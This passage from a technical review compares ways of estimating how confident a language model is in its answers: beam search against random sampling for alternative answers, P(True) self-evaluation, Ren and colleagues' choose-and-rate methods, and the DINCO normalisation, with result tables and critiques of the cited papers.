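- CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple choice, with the model writing out the text of its chosen option.

The first four sets supplied 1,490 to 2,000 questions each, CommonsenseQA 1,221 and ARC-Challenge 447. Answers could be at most 20 tokens long. Each score used ten alternatives, and DeBERTa's entailment probability served as the similarity s. The table shows PRR averaged over the six sets:

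| Model | Probability of the greedy answer | Dissimilarity, random draws | Dissimilarity, beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.410 ± 0.019 | 0.505 ± 0.018 | 0.543 ± 0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.344 ± 0.031 | 0.379 ± 0.028 | 0.417 ± 0.026 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.471 ± 0.023 | 0.630 ± 0.021 | 0.650 ± 0.022 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 0.292 ± 0.022 | 0.206 ± 0.019 | 0.252 ± 0.022 |
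| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.376 ± 0.030 | 0.477 ± 0.037 | 0.478 ± 0.031 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruct | 0.289 ± 0.067 | 0.327 ± 0.066 | 0.355 ± 0.062 |

Beam search raised the average for every model, by 0.001 to 0.046. Of the 30 averages for dissimilarity, the two scores based on pairwise similarity, and two versions of CoCoA, 29 rose and one stayed the same. For the base version of Gemma, the average AUROC of dissimilarity rose from 0.836 to 0.848.

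Many of the gains are no larger than the reported error margins. But both versions score the same answers to the same questions, so they share much of the noise, and a paired test, which the paper doesn't report, could detect smaller differences than these margins suggest. Some of the margins are also doubtful. In the detailed results, the base and instruction-tuned Gemma models have different scores but the same margins on every question set, so one set of margins was probably copied from the other.

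The choice of score mattered more than the source of the alternatives. For the base version of Gemma, semantic entropy with random draws had a PRR of 0.401. Switching to dissimilarity raised it by 0.229, and then replacing the random draws with beams added 0.020. For each model, the best beam-based score beat the best score without beams by 0.001 to 0.042.

The score for semantic entropy rose from 0.401 to 0.472 with beam search, but part of that gain may come from a change of formula, because only the beam version weights each meaning by its probability. The score for the average dissimilarity between all pairs of alternatives hardly changed (0.469 against 0.467). Like semantic entropy, this measure describes the question rather than the returned answer.

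### Where beams did worse

Using beams instead of random draws improved dissimilarity in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. The largest losses were for the instruction-tuned Gemma, where PRR fell from 0.549 to 0.413 on TriviaQA and from 0.415 to 0.321 on Web Questions. Its average still rose because dissimilarity with random draws was almost useless on the other four sets, with PRRs of 0.02 to 0.11, and beams improved all four. Even so, the probability of the greedy answer was a better score for this model, and it needs no alternative answers. On TriviaQA, the best score for this model estimates the number of distinct meanings from pairwise similarities between random draws, and it reached a PRR of 0.578.

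On HotpotQA, beam search lowered PRR for all three base models, by 0.015 to 0.027, but raised it for all three instruction-tuned models, by 0.077 to 0.205. The other three cases where it lowered PRR were with Qwen on multiple-choice questions.

The effect of beam search also depends on the similarity measure. When Fadeeva and colleagues replaced DeBERTa with a model trained to rate how similar two sentences are, beams still improved dissimilarity for the base version of Gemma, from 0.567 to 0.598, but worsened eccentricity, from 0.560 to 0.542.

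In a separate test, the system returned the top beam search answer instead of the greedy one. Using beams as the alternatives improved dissimilarity for five of the six models and made it slightly worse for the base version of Qwen. A system that already uses beam search gets these alternatives without generating anything more. A system that returns the greedy answer has to run beam search too, and ten beams take roughly as much computation as sampling ten answers. Hashimoto and colleagues found that beam search often makes the answer's own probability less useful as a score, but this doesn't conflict with these results, because here the beams only supply alternatives.

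No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026.

### How many beams, and how long an answer

Fadeeva and colleagues varied the number of alternatives from 1 to 15 on TriviaQA with the base version of Gemma. With two or more, beam search generally gave a higher PRR than random sampling. Beam search came close to its best result with three to five alternatives, while random sampling improved slowly and stayed behind. In tests on smaller samples with Llama and Qwen, PRR also levelled off at about five beams. On ARC-Challenge, which has few possible answers, two beams were enough. A developer could therefore use five beams instead of ten random draws and generate about half as many answers.

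Beam search has an advantage over random sampling mainly when answers are short. Fadeeva and colleagues sorted questions from TriviaQA and CoQA by the length of Gemma's greedy answer. Beam search was clearly better for the shortest answers, but the gap became negligible at about seven tokens. Longer answers spread the model's probability over more wordings, so ten beams cover less of it and random draws repeat less often.

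With the base version of Llama on TriviaQA, beams improved answer quality over random draws by a wider margin as the system rejected more answers. Ties may explain this, because ten random draws often give the same uncertainty estimate for a returned answer with probability 0.99 as for one with 0.95. The beam estimates would be about 0.01 and 0.05 if the other beams disagree with the returned answer. When the system rejects most answers, it has to choose among confident answers like these.

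### Other ways to choose ten alternatives

Beam search and plain random sampling aren't the only options. On 500 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, Fadeeva and colleagues also tried three others:

- drawing at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7, with weights meant to undo the effect of the temperature;
- diverse beam search, which penalises overlap between groups of beams, in eight settings;
- mixed sets, with one to nine beams and the rest drawn at random from the answers outside those beams.

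The table shows the PRR of dissimilarity for the two base models, with the lowest and highest result where there were several settings:

| Source of the ten alternatives | Gemma, TriviaQA | Gemma, CoQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beams | 0.771 | 0.561 | 0.623 | 0.502 |
| Random draws, T = 1 | 0.742 | 0.465 | 0.599 | 0.431 |
| Random draws, all temperatures | 0.680–0.742 | 0.372–0.468 | 0.555–0.610 | 0.304–0.451 |
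| Diverse beams | 0.753–0.770 | 0.493–0.547 | 0.591–0.631 | 0.395–0.466 |
| Mixed sets | 0.757–0.784 | 0.503–0.551 | 0.597–0.655 | 0.386–0.519 |

Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that plain beam search is a reasonable default. Mixed sets had the highest result in three of the four columns, but the best number of beams varied between three, four and five, and the wrong choice could lower the result by more than 0.1. The comparison also favours mixed sets because it uses their best result from nine settings on the same 500 questions. Diverse beams worked poorly with eccentricity, whose PRR was negative in all eight settings for Llama on TriviaQA.

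The test of temperature isn't entirely fair. Drawing at temperature T changes each answer's probability, so a draw's weight should be its original probability divided by its changed one. The paper gives this weight as p(y | x)^(1 − 1/T), which is correct for answers of a single token. In longer answers, the model rescales the probabilities at every step by a term that depends on the tokens so far:

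Z_t = Σ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)^(1/T), summed over every token v.

The correct weight for an answer of n tokens is p(y | x)^(1 − 1/T) × Z₁ × … × Zₙ, but the printed formula leaves out the Z terms. In the vitamin example with each word as a token and T = 2, a draw of "Vitamin C" should count 2.3 times as much as a draw of "K", but the printed formula gives 1.4 times. If the software follows the formula, the results at temperatures other than 1 may be too low. The omission doesn't affect the comparison with draws at T = 1, where every Z term is 1.

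The test also doesn't try lowering the temperature and averaging the draws without weights, which many developers would try first. Kuhn and colleagues found that T = 0.5 worked best for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, so draws at T = 1 may not be the strongest baseline.

### More than a better estimate

Mixed sets did not consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than beams alone, though they should do at least as well if beams worked only by estimating dissimilarity more accurately. In a mixed set, each beam keeps its own probability and the random draws share the rest equally, which removes the bias. With two beams and two draws on the vitamin question, the estimate is exactly 0.60, because every string outside the two beams disagrees with "Vitamin C".

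The weights have a similarly uncertain effect. Giving all ten beams equal weight makes the estimate much less accurate, as the value of 0.75 for "Vitamin C" showed, but it raised PRR from 0.623 to 0.668 for Llama on TriviaQA. In the other three tests, equal weights lowered PRR by 0.006 to 0.032.

One possible explanation is that agreement among the model's most likely answers is a better sign of correctness than agreement among all its possible answers. Random draws include some odd strings that are weak evidence of whether the model knows the answer. For example, the ten draws for a question whose likely answers are numbers included "no" and "n6". Beams mostly leave such strings out or give them little weight. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

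### Near-duplicates and access to probabilities

Beam search guarantees different token sequences but not different meanings. For the question "what currency does cyprus use?", five of Gemma's ten beams were "Euro", "euro", "Euros", "EURO" and "euros". The same text can even appear more than once. On a CoQA question, three beams were "Boundaries.", with probabilities of 0.185, 0.029 and 0.028, presumably because different token sequences produced the same text.

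These near-duplicates don't distort the weights, since each beam adds only its own probability and a shared meaning should get the sum. But they take up places that could have gone to other answers, and the similarity model has to recognise them as equivalent. In long outputs, they can fill the whole beam. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) reports that most similarities between beams exceeded 0.95 when Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B worked through multi-step reasoning questions. A score based on agreement among such beams would be high for almost any answer.

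Many hosted models don't give the access that beam search requires. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate the probabilities empirically for these models. That means counting how often each answer appears in repeated samples, which brings back the noise that beam search was meant to remove.

### Random draws that repeat less

Other methods reduce repetition but keep some randomness. *Stochastic Beams and Where To Find Them* (Kool, Van Hoof and Welling, 2019) introduced a version of beam search that samples sequences without drawing the same one twice, and used the samples to estimate translation quality and model entropy with low variance. Two later papers, *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) and *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, aim for answers that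 differ in meaning, not just in wording. The second penalises repeated meanings during generation, then corrects the resulting bias.

*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling method that needs no correction when estimating averages such as dissimilarity. All possible answers are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability. An ordinary draw picks a random point and returns the answer there. The paper's simplest method instead takes M evenly spaced points and shifts them all by the same random amount. Each point is still equally likely to land anywhere, so each draw follows the model's own probabilities, but the points can't cluster.

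On the vitamin question, the four points are 0.25 apart and "Vitamin C" covers a length of 0.40, so one or two points always land on it. The estimated dissimilarity is therefore 0.75 with probability 0.4 and 0.50 with probability 0.6. Its mean is 0.60, the true value, and its standard error is 0.12, half that of four independent draws. With ten points, exactly four always land on "Vitamin C", so the estimate is exactly 0.60 every time.

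On four reasoning benchmarks, Li and colleagues' method needed 25–47% fewer samples than independent sampling to have the same chance of getting at least one right answer. They tested it on reasoning and on training models, not on confidence scores. If used to estimate dissimilarity, it would avoid the bias that made "Tim Allen" look safe and give steadier estimates than ordinary draws. The guarantee doesn't cover semantic entropy, because semantic entropy isn't a simple average over the draws.

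## Judging an answer with its rivals in view

A language model can also judge an answer after generating it. The best-known score of this kind is P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Alternative answers can help with this judgement, and decoding determines which ones are available. The prompt can list them beside the proposed answer, or the model can rate each answer separately and a formula can compare the ratings.

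### A question about the answer

The prompt stops just before the model would choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False", and software reads the probability of each option. If "(A)" has probability 0.24 and "(B)" has 0.56, with the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30. Unlike sequence probability, this score comes from a single token, so it doesn't automatically shrink as the answer gets longer or get split between different wordings.

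Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022 and tested it on four models that had only been pretrained, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, supplying the missing last word of a passage, school mathematics and Python programming. Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. The largest model's answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

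In another test, the model drew five answers at T = 1 and then judged one of them with all five in view. For the vitamin question, the list might contain "Vitamin C" twice, "Vitamin K" twice and "K" once, and the prompt would ask whether "Vitamin C" is correct. Seeing the five answers clearly improved self-evaluation on tasks with short answers. It helped less in mathematics and programming, where the model had to judge a whole written solution.

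A list of sampled answers can help a model judge a proposed answer in two ways. The list may contain the right answer, which the model might recognise even if it rarely generates it. Repeats also show how often the model gives each answer, the same information an agreement score uses. One of the prompts encouraged counting through its six hand-written worked examples. The proposed answer appears three times among the five listed ideas in the three examples labelled true, and once in the three labelled false. A model could therefore label all six correctly by counting, without knowing any of the facts.

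Beam search could also supply the list of answers. On the vitamin question, five beams always include some wording of "vitamin K", while five random draws do so 97% of the time. But each beam is a different string, so the list would have no repeats for the model to count. Kadavath and colleagues used only random draws.

P(True) ranked answers better than it estimated their chance of being right. Without examples from the task, its values tended to be close to 0.5, and almost all arithmetic answers, right or wrong, scored above 0.5. The paper calls this condition "zero-shot", although the prompt still included the six handwritten examples. Adding twenty examples from the same task made P(True) reasonably well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues report that extra examples improved calibration more than AUROC. A developer who only needs to decide which answers to withhold may therefore gain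 little from them.

### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

The same models did well on true-or-false questions about answers that people had written for multiple-choice tests, but they did worse on their own answers. A wrong option in a test may look implausible to any capable model, but a wrong answer that a model generated itself usually had a fairly high probability under that model. If a model has learned in training to associate vitamin C strongly with blood clotting, that association can affect both its answer and its judgement of the answer. The model also has no explicit way of telling whether the text it is judging is its own.

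Kadavath and colleagues had models of different sizes judge one another's answers. Answers from smaller models were always easier to classify as right or wrong, and larger models were better judges. This suggests that weaker models make errors that are easier to spot. It doesn't prove that a model judges its own answers especially poorly, because the answers also differed in quality. A better test would have a model judge both its own answers and equally accurate answers from an unrelated model.

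### Choosing an answer and rating it

Listing the alternatives also makes it possible to ask which one is best. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, compared this approach with separate ratings. Their main model was Google's PaLM 2 Large, which drew four answers per question at T = 1. They removed duplicates and then used the remaining answers in three ways:

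- **Choosing.** The prompt labels the answers A, B, C and so on, and asks for the best one. The system returns the answer whose letter has the highest probability and uses that probability as its confidence.
- **Rating.** The prompt shows one answer and asks whether it is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe". The score is the probability of "Yes", much like P(True), and the system returns the answer with the highest score.
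- **Combining.** The system chooses an answer by letter, discards the letter's probability, and then rates the chosen answer separately.

In a multiple-choice question, the probability a model gives to an option's letter is a poor measure of its confidence in that option, because it depends on the other options. Suppose a model is 90% sure that vitamin K is right, and the options are "Vitamin C", "Vitamin K" and "K". It might give the letters probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, so no option would score above 0.45. If "K" were not on the list, "Vitamin K" could score 0.90. The probability can also be too high when every option is wrong. With only "Vitamin C" and "Vitamin D" to choose from, the model might give "Vitamin C" 0.95 because it is the better of the two.

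Ren and colleagues describe an unnormalised score as a remedy for splitting, but the formula in their paper is the logarithm of the letter's probability. The letters still have to share the total probability, and taking a logarithm doesn't change the ranking.

They tested the methods on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and on TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows accuracy and AUROC:

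| Method | TruthfulQA, PaLM 2: accuracy | TruthfulQA, PaLM 2: AUROC | TruthfulQA, GPT-3: AUROC | TL;DR, PaLM 2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of the answer | 48.2% | 0.398 | 0.405 | 0.498 |
| Normalised probability | 52.8% | 0.501 | 0.421 | 0.532 |
| Choosing by letter | 58.3% | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| Choosing, scored by "none of the above" | 58.1% | 0.726 | not available | 0.495 |
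| Rating each answer | 59.1% | 0.738 | 0.485 | 0.523 |
| Rating each answer with the others listed | 59.0% | 0.688 | 0.514 | 0.552 |
| Choosing, then rating | 58.3% | 0.738 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Choosing, then rating, minus "none of the above" | 58.1% | 0.753 | not available | 0.521 |

Most of the methods return different answers, so their AUROCs are measured on different errors. But choosing by letter and choosing then rating return the same answers and differ only in the score. With PaLM 2 on TruthfulQA, the separate rating raised AUROC from 0.532 to 0.738, which is strong evidence that the lower figure came from using the letter's probability as the score.

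The results for GPT-3 are much weaker. Self-evaluation raised its AUROC only from below chance to about chance. Choosing by letter still raised its accuracy from 67.2% to 72.2%, because the model could often pick the better of several answers to one question, even though its scores could not be used to identify which questions it had answered correctly.

On TL;DR, every AUROC is between 0.467 and 0.552. With 1,000 summaries, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.02, so the best result is only about one standard error above normalised probability. The grades also came from a model that predicts human ratings of summaries with 71% accuracy, and random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5. The judge on TruthfulQA was more reliable, matching human verdicts on truthfulness 90–95% of the time. But it graded only truthfulness, while the rating prompt also covered whether an answer was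 informative, unbiased and safe. A true but uninformative answer could get a low rating and still count as right.

Listing the other answers during rating lowered AUROC from 0.738 to 0.688 for PaLM 2 on TruthfulQA, but raised it slightly in the other two comparisons. A similar list had also helped in 2022. One possible reason for the drop is that Ren and colleagues removed duplicates, so the model couldn't see which answers it gave most often. Another is that several sampled answers may repeat the same misconception in different words, making it look well supported.

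The order of the options mattered little. Averaging the letter probabilities over every possible order changed PaLM 2's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.532 to 0.521 and took much more computation. Order can matter far more in ready-made tests. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the right option came first in all 817 questions of the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that it used, so a model that always chose the first letter would get a perfect score. This flaw doesn't affect Ren and colleagues' experiment, because its options were the model's own sampled answers.

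In another experiment, PaLM 2 criticised and rewrote its answers before rating them. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 66.3%, but AUROC fell from 0.738 to 0.706. Rewriting may have removed the errors that were easiest to detect.

### "None of the above"

A "none of the above" option gives the model an alternative when every sampled answer is wrong. Ren and colleagues added it to the list and used its probability as a measure of doubt. The system still returned the best of the sampled answers, but its confidence was

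g = −p("none of the above" | question, all options).

This raised PaLM 2's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.532 to 0.726 with almost the same accuracy. In the combined method, they subtracted the same probability from the separate rating:

g = p("Yes" | question, chosen answer) − p("none of the above" | question, all options).

The extra gain was small, from 0.738 to 0.753, which suggests that the separate rating already contained most of the information. The option could not be tested on GPT-3 because its interface reported probabilities for only the five most likely tokens.

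Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration worsened. Even their 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it five or twenty worked examples did not fix this.

Both findings can be true, because a probability can be far too low and still rank questions correctly. Suppose a model gives "none of the above" a probability of 0.02 when one of its answers is right and 0.10 when all are wrong. The model will never choose that option, but the option's probability separates the two cases perfectly. A system that declined to answer only when the model chose "none of the above" would therefore decline too rarely. A system could work much better if it declined whenever that probability exceeded a threshold set using graded questions,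 perhaps 0.05 in this example.

The models and tasks also differed, so PaLM 2 may have handled the "none of the above" option better. On TL;DR, the probability of that option was no better than guessing.

### Failures on smaller models

P(True) has done much worse in several later experiments. Chen and colleagues tested it on OPT-2.7B after tuning the model on CoQA, and it had an AUROC of 0.510, compared with 0.742 for perplexity on the same answers. Fadeeva and colleagues tested P(True) on the six models they used for beam search. Its average PRR, which is 0 for random rejection, ranged from −0.114 for the instruction-tuned Qwen 3 8B to 0.110 for the base version. The probability of the greedy answer had a PRR of at least 0.289 for every model.

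Model size doesn't explain all the evidence. OPT-30B has eleven times as many parameters as OPT-2.7B, but its AUROC on CoQA was only 0.513. GPT-3, which is larger still, was close to chance on TruthfulQA. Some small models have done well. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) reports AUROCs for plain P(True) on TriviaQA of 0.720 for Qwen 3 1.7B, 0.826 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.817 for Qwen 3 8B.

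Size may matter more within a family of models than across families. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's experiments, Qwen 3 32B reached 0.862, the highest of the three Qwen models. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did better than one with 1.5 billion. But it found no simple relationship with size across families, and a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters differed in reliability from models of similar size.

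The prompt is a more likely cause of some failures. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B had negative PRRs in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests but AUROCs of 0.702 and 0.817 in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's. The PRRs are averages over six question sets and the AUROCs cover only TriviaQA, so the questions may explain part of the difference. The prompts also differed. Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked for "Yes" or "No" and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of both words.

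Dividing the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False" can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose a model gives "True" 0.30 and "False" 0.05 for one answer, and gives each word 0.45 for another, with the remaining probability in both cases spread over other tokens. The raw probability of "True" is higher for the second answer. After the division, the scores are 0.86 and 0.50, so the first answer ranks higher.

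Chen and colleagues argue that prompts designed for one model may not work on another. Their version of P(True) may also have had a mismatch between its prompt and its score. The prompt labels the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", so a model that followed the format would start with "(A)" or "(B)", but the paper defines the score as the probability that the next token is "True". The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because a simpler prompt that compared the words "correct" and "wrong" did no better on CoQA, with an AUROC of 0.508.

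A model that ignores the requested format may still have useful information about its answer. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ten followed the format more than 96% of the time. The other, Llama 3.2 1B, followed it only 27.7% of the time, but 71.6% of its replies contained a usable confidence value. Developers should check for formatting failures before concluding that a model can't judge its answers.

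Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on P(True) in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests. It lowered the PRR for Gemma and Qwen but raised it for Llama, from 0.015 to 0.072. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU and found the tuned versions more accurate but worse calibrated. That experiment measured the probability of the answer itself, so it doesn't show how well the models rank answers by P(True).

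There is also still little evidence on small models. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) notes that most evaluations have used large commercial models and general-knowledge questions. Anyone planning to use P(True) on a small model needs to test it on their own combination of model, prompt and question type.

### Dividing by the ratings of the alternatives

A high confidence rating is weak evidence that an answer is correct if the model rates incompatible answers just as highly. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute such conflicting ratings to suggestibility, meaning that when a model has little information about a subject, seeing a claim in the prompt can raise its confidence in it. For example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim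 that he was born in 1990.

Their method, DINCO (distractor-normalised coherence), uses these inconsistencies to correct the rating. The model rates the returned answer and each alternative in separate prompts. Suppose r(y) is the rating of answer y, q(y) is the confidence the model would give without the effect of suggestion, and β is the factor by which suggestion inflates every rating for this question:

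r(y) = β × q(y).

If exactly one of the answers is right, the values of q should add up to 1. The ratings then add up to β, so dividing by their total recovers q:

q(y) = r(y) / (sum of the ratings of all the answers).

Suppose a model rates "Vitamin C" at 0.8, "Vitamin K" at 0.9 and "Vitamin D" at 0.3. Dividing by the total of 2.0 lowers the confidence in "Vitamin C" from 0.8 to 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, a system using the original rating would return this wrong answer, while one using the corrected rating would decline to answer.

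DINCO divides by the total of the ratings only when that total exceeds 1. If the three ratings were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, it would leave the confidence in "Vitamin C" at 0.5. Dividing by 0.7 would raise it to 0.71, even though the low total may mean that the right answer is missing from the list.

Dividing by the total keeps the answers to one question in the same order, so "Vitamin K" would still rank above "Vitamin C", with 0.45 against 0.40. But dividing changes the order of returned answers across questions, because the total varies from question to question.

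The assumption that suggestion inflates every rating by the same factor is probably not exactly true. Appearing in a prompt may raise a famous name's rating more than an obscure one's. But Wang and Stengel-Eskin did find the pattern their explanation predicts. Qwen 3 8B rated ten answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and the total rating was higher on average when its main answer was wrong. Totals above 1 were also common when the main answer was right, possibly because some of those answers were correct guesses.

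Large models can be suggestible too. One question in the paper asks how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. GPT-4.1 answered 2 with 100% confidence, but the correct answer is 3. In separate prompts, it gave each of the other whole numbers from 1 to 10 a confidence of 80% or 100%. Dividing its confidence in 2 by the total for all ten answers lowered that confidence to 10%.

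Such contradictions show up only if each answer is rated in its own prompt. If a single prompt asks for several guesses and their probabilities, the model can use arithmetic to make the numbers add up to 1. That approach also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in most of the tests. For Qwen 3 8B on TriviaQA, asking for ten guesses together gave an AUROC of 0.604, compared with 0.791 when asking for a percentage for one answer.

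### Repeated alternatives

Simply adding up the ratings would count the same meaning more than once. If the alternatives include both "Vitamin K" and "K", each rated 0.9, the total rises from 2.0 to 2.9 and the confidence in "Vitamin C" falls to 0.28, even though the extra wording adds no evidence against vitamin C.

DINCO therefore gives each alternative c two weights, both computed by a small entailment model:

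u(c) = 1 / (sum, over all alternatives c′, of the probability that c′ entails c)

d(c) = average probability, in both directions, that c and the returned answer contradict each other.

The sum for u(c) includes c itself. "Vitamin K" and "K" entail each other, so each gets a weight of 1/2 and together they add 0.9 to the total, as a single answer would. The second weight removes alternatives that agree with the returned answer. If one alternative were "ascorbic acid", another name for vitamin C, d(c) should be close to 0. The corrected confidence in the returned answer ŷ is

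q(ŷ) = r(ŷ) / max(1, r(ŷ) + Σ r(c) × u(c) × d(c)), summed over the alternatives.

These weights make a large difference. For Qwen 3 8B on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.817 without dividing, 0.853 when dividing by the weighted total, and 0.778 when dividing by the unweighted total. The choice of entailment model mattered much less. Across four such models, the full method's AUROC changed by at most 0.014 for any of the four language models tested.

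The division can also penalise a reasonable answer. One question was what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. Qwen answered "A gun" and rated it 1.00, while the reference answer is "A machine gun". Qwen also rated a bomb, a stash of drugs and a jar of pickles at 0.99 or 1.00. Dividing by the weighted total of 5.91 lowered the confidence in "A gun" to 0.17. This low score correctly reflects how readily the model gives other answers high ratings, but many graders would mark "A gun" correct.

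Questions with several right answers are also a problem. If a question asks for the name of a civil rights leader, several names deserve high ratings, but the entailment model may treat them as contradictory. Dividing each rating by their total would then make a right answer look doubtful. The letter probabilities in Ren and colleagues' method have the same problem.

### When generating and judging disagree

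The answer a model is most likely to generate is often not the one it rates highest. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared the two for Qwen 3 8B, using ten beam search answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The two answers matched on only 592 questions. The true rate of agreement may be somewhat higher, because answers counted as matching only if an entailment model was more than 90% confident that they meant the same thing. Many ratings are also close to 1, so tiny differences can determine which answer is rated highest.

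DINCO averages the corrected rating with a score for agreement among random draws. The agreement score counts the returned answer as an extra draw. If the returned answer is "Vitamin C" and two of five random draws match it, the agreement score is (1 + 2) / 6 = 0.50. Averaging this with the corrected rating of 0.40 gives a final confidence of 0.45.

The table compares AUROC for these scores. The five open models answered TriviaQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions from SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions.

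| Model | P(True) | Answer's probability | Agreement, ten draws | Corrected P(True) | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.720 | 0.774 | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.835 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.826 | 0.764 | 0.808 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.702 | 0.790 | 0.713 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.817 | 0.819 | 0.785 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.862 | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.880 | 0.863 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.644 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.786 |
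| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.662 | 0.762 |

Dividing by the alternatives' ratings improved P(True) for all seven models, by 0.018 to 0.089. Adding agreement helped six of them but slightly hurt Qwen 3 32B. For the two commercial models, the answer's probability separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as DINCO did, and it required no alternatives.

DINCO's advantage over the answer's probability was clearer in calibration. For GPT-4.1, ECE was 0.089 with DINCO and 0.263 with the answer's probability. But the full method wasn't always the best calibrated. For Qwen 3 1.7B, adding agreement to the corrected rating raised ECE from 0.084 to 0.177.

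In a test with Qwen 3 8B on TriviaQA, DINCO with five alternatives and five random draws also did better than agreement among 100 random draws. DINCO also uses short prompts that ask for ratings, which the usual comparison of ten calls with 100 leaves out. With these prompts included, DINCO used 32% more computation than agreement among ten draws, and agreement among 100 draws used 7.6 times as much as DINCO. Increasing the number of draws from ten to 100 barely improved the agreement method's results.

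DINCO does better partly because it produces fewer ties. Two randomly chosen questions had different scores 67% of the time with P(True), 73% with agreement among ten draws, 83% with agreement among a hundred, and 99.8% with DINCO. Many of Qwen's wrong answers had the highest possible P(True), so any threshold that accepted a useful share of the right answers also accepted at least 24% of the wrong ones. DINCO breaks many of those ties by dividing by the alternatives' ratings.

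### How to find the alternatives

A good list of rival answers needs ones that the model would rate highly, but rating every possible answer is infeasible. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use beam search, assuming that a model tends to rate the answers it is likely to generate as plausible. In their tests, the answers found this way usually had high ratings and contradicted the main answer, with fairly little repetition among them.

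For hosted models that reveal only the most probable tokens at each step, they use an approximation. The model generates its main answer, and software notes the other likely tokens at each position. On the vitamin question, the software would find "K" as an alternative first token and "K" or "D" as alternatives after "Vitamin". It turns these into the openings "K", "Vitamin K" and "Vitamin D", ranks them by probability, and asks the model to complete the most probable ones. This takes about as much computation as beam search.

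If a provider reveals no probabilities, a prompt can ask the model for a list of possible answers. The model then rates each answer by stating a percentage. This version worked less well on SimpleQA:

| Score and model | Alternatives from token probabilities | Alternatives from a list prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected rating, GPT-4.1 | 0.729 | 0.607 |
| DINCO, GPT-4.1 | 0.786 | 0.605 |
| Corrected rating, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.662 | 0.595 |
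| DINCO, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.762 | 0.697 |

For GPT-4.1, the list version of DINCO was also much worse than agreement among ten draws, which needs only text and had an AUROC of 0.750. The list prompt produced the most distinct alternatives of any method tested, so variety alone didn't improve the score.

The comparison changes both the source of the alternatives and the form of the ratings, so either could have caused the decline. When a separate test on TriviaQA kept beam search but replaced P(True) with stated percentages, DINCO's AUROC fell by only 0.007 to 0.026 across four small models. The form of the ratings is therefore a less likely cause, though GPT-4.1 and Gemini may behave differently on SimpleQA.

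Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tried to reduce computation by asking the model for a rating right after it generated each alternative, in the same conversation. The method then needed 10% more computation than ten random draws, down from 32% more. They describe the calibration as similar, but AUROC fell for all four models tested, by 0.013 to 0.045. They suggest, but haven't tested, using a smaller model to generate the alternatives.

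The split between alternatives and random draws needs little tuning. Results stayed strong when anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of the budget went to alternatives, but were worse when the whole budget went to either one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin don't report a version of DINCO that rates randomly drawn alternatives, so it's unknown how much of its improvement comes from beam search.

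## Training a model to judge its own likely answers

P(True) performed close to chance on most of the OPT models Chen and colleagues tested. A developer who has questions with known answers can instead train the model to judge its answers. The training examples are answers the model generated, so decoding determines which right and wrong answers it learns from.

The method is called ASPIRE, an acronym of the paper's title. It trains in two stages, and neither changes the language model's own parameters.

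### ASPIRE step by step

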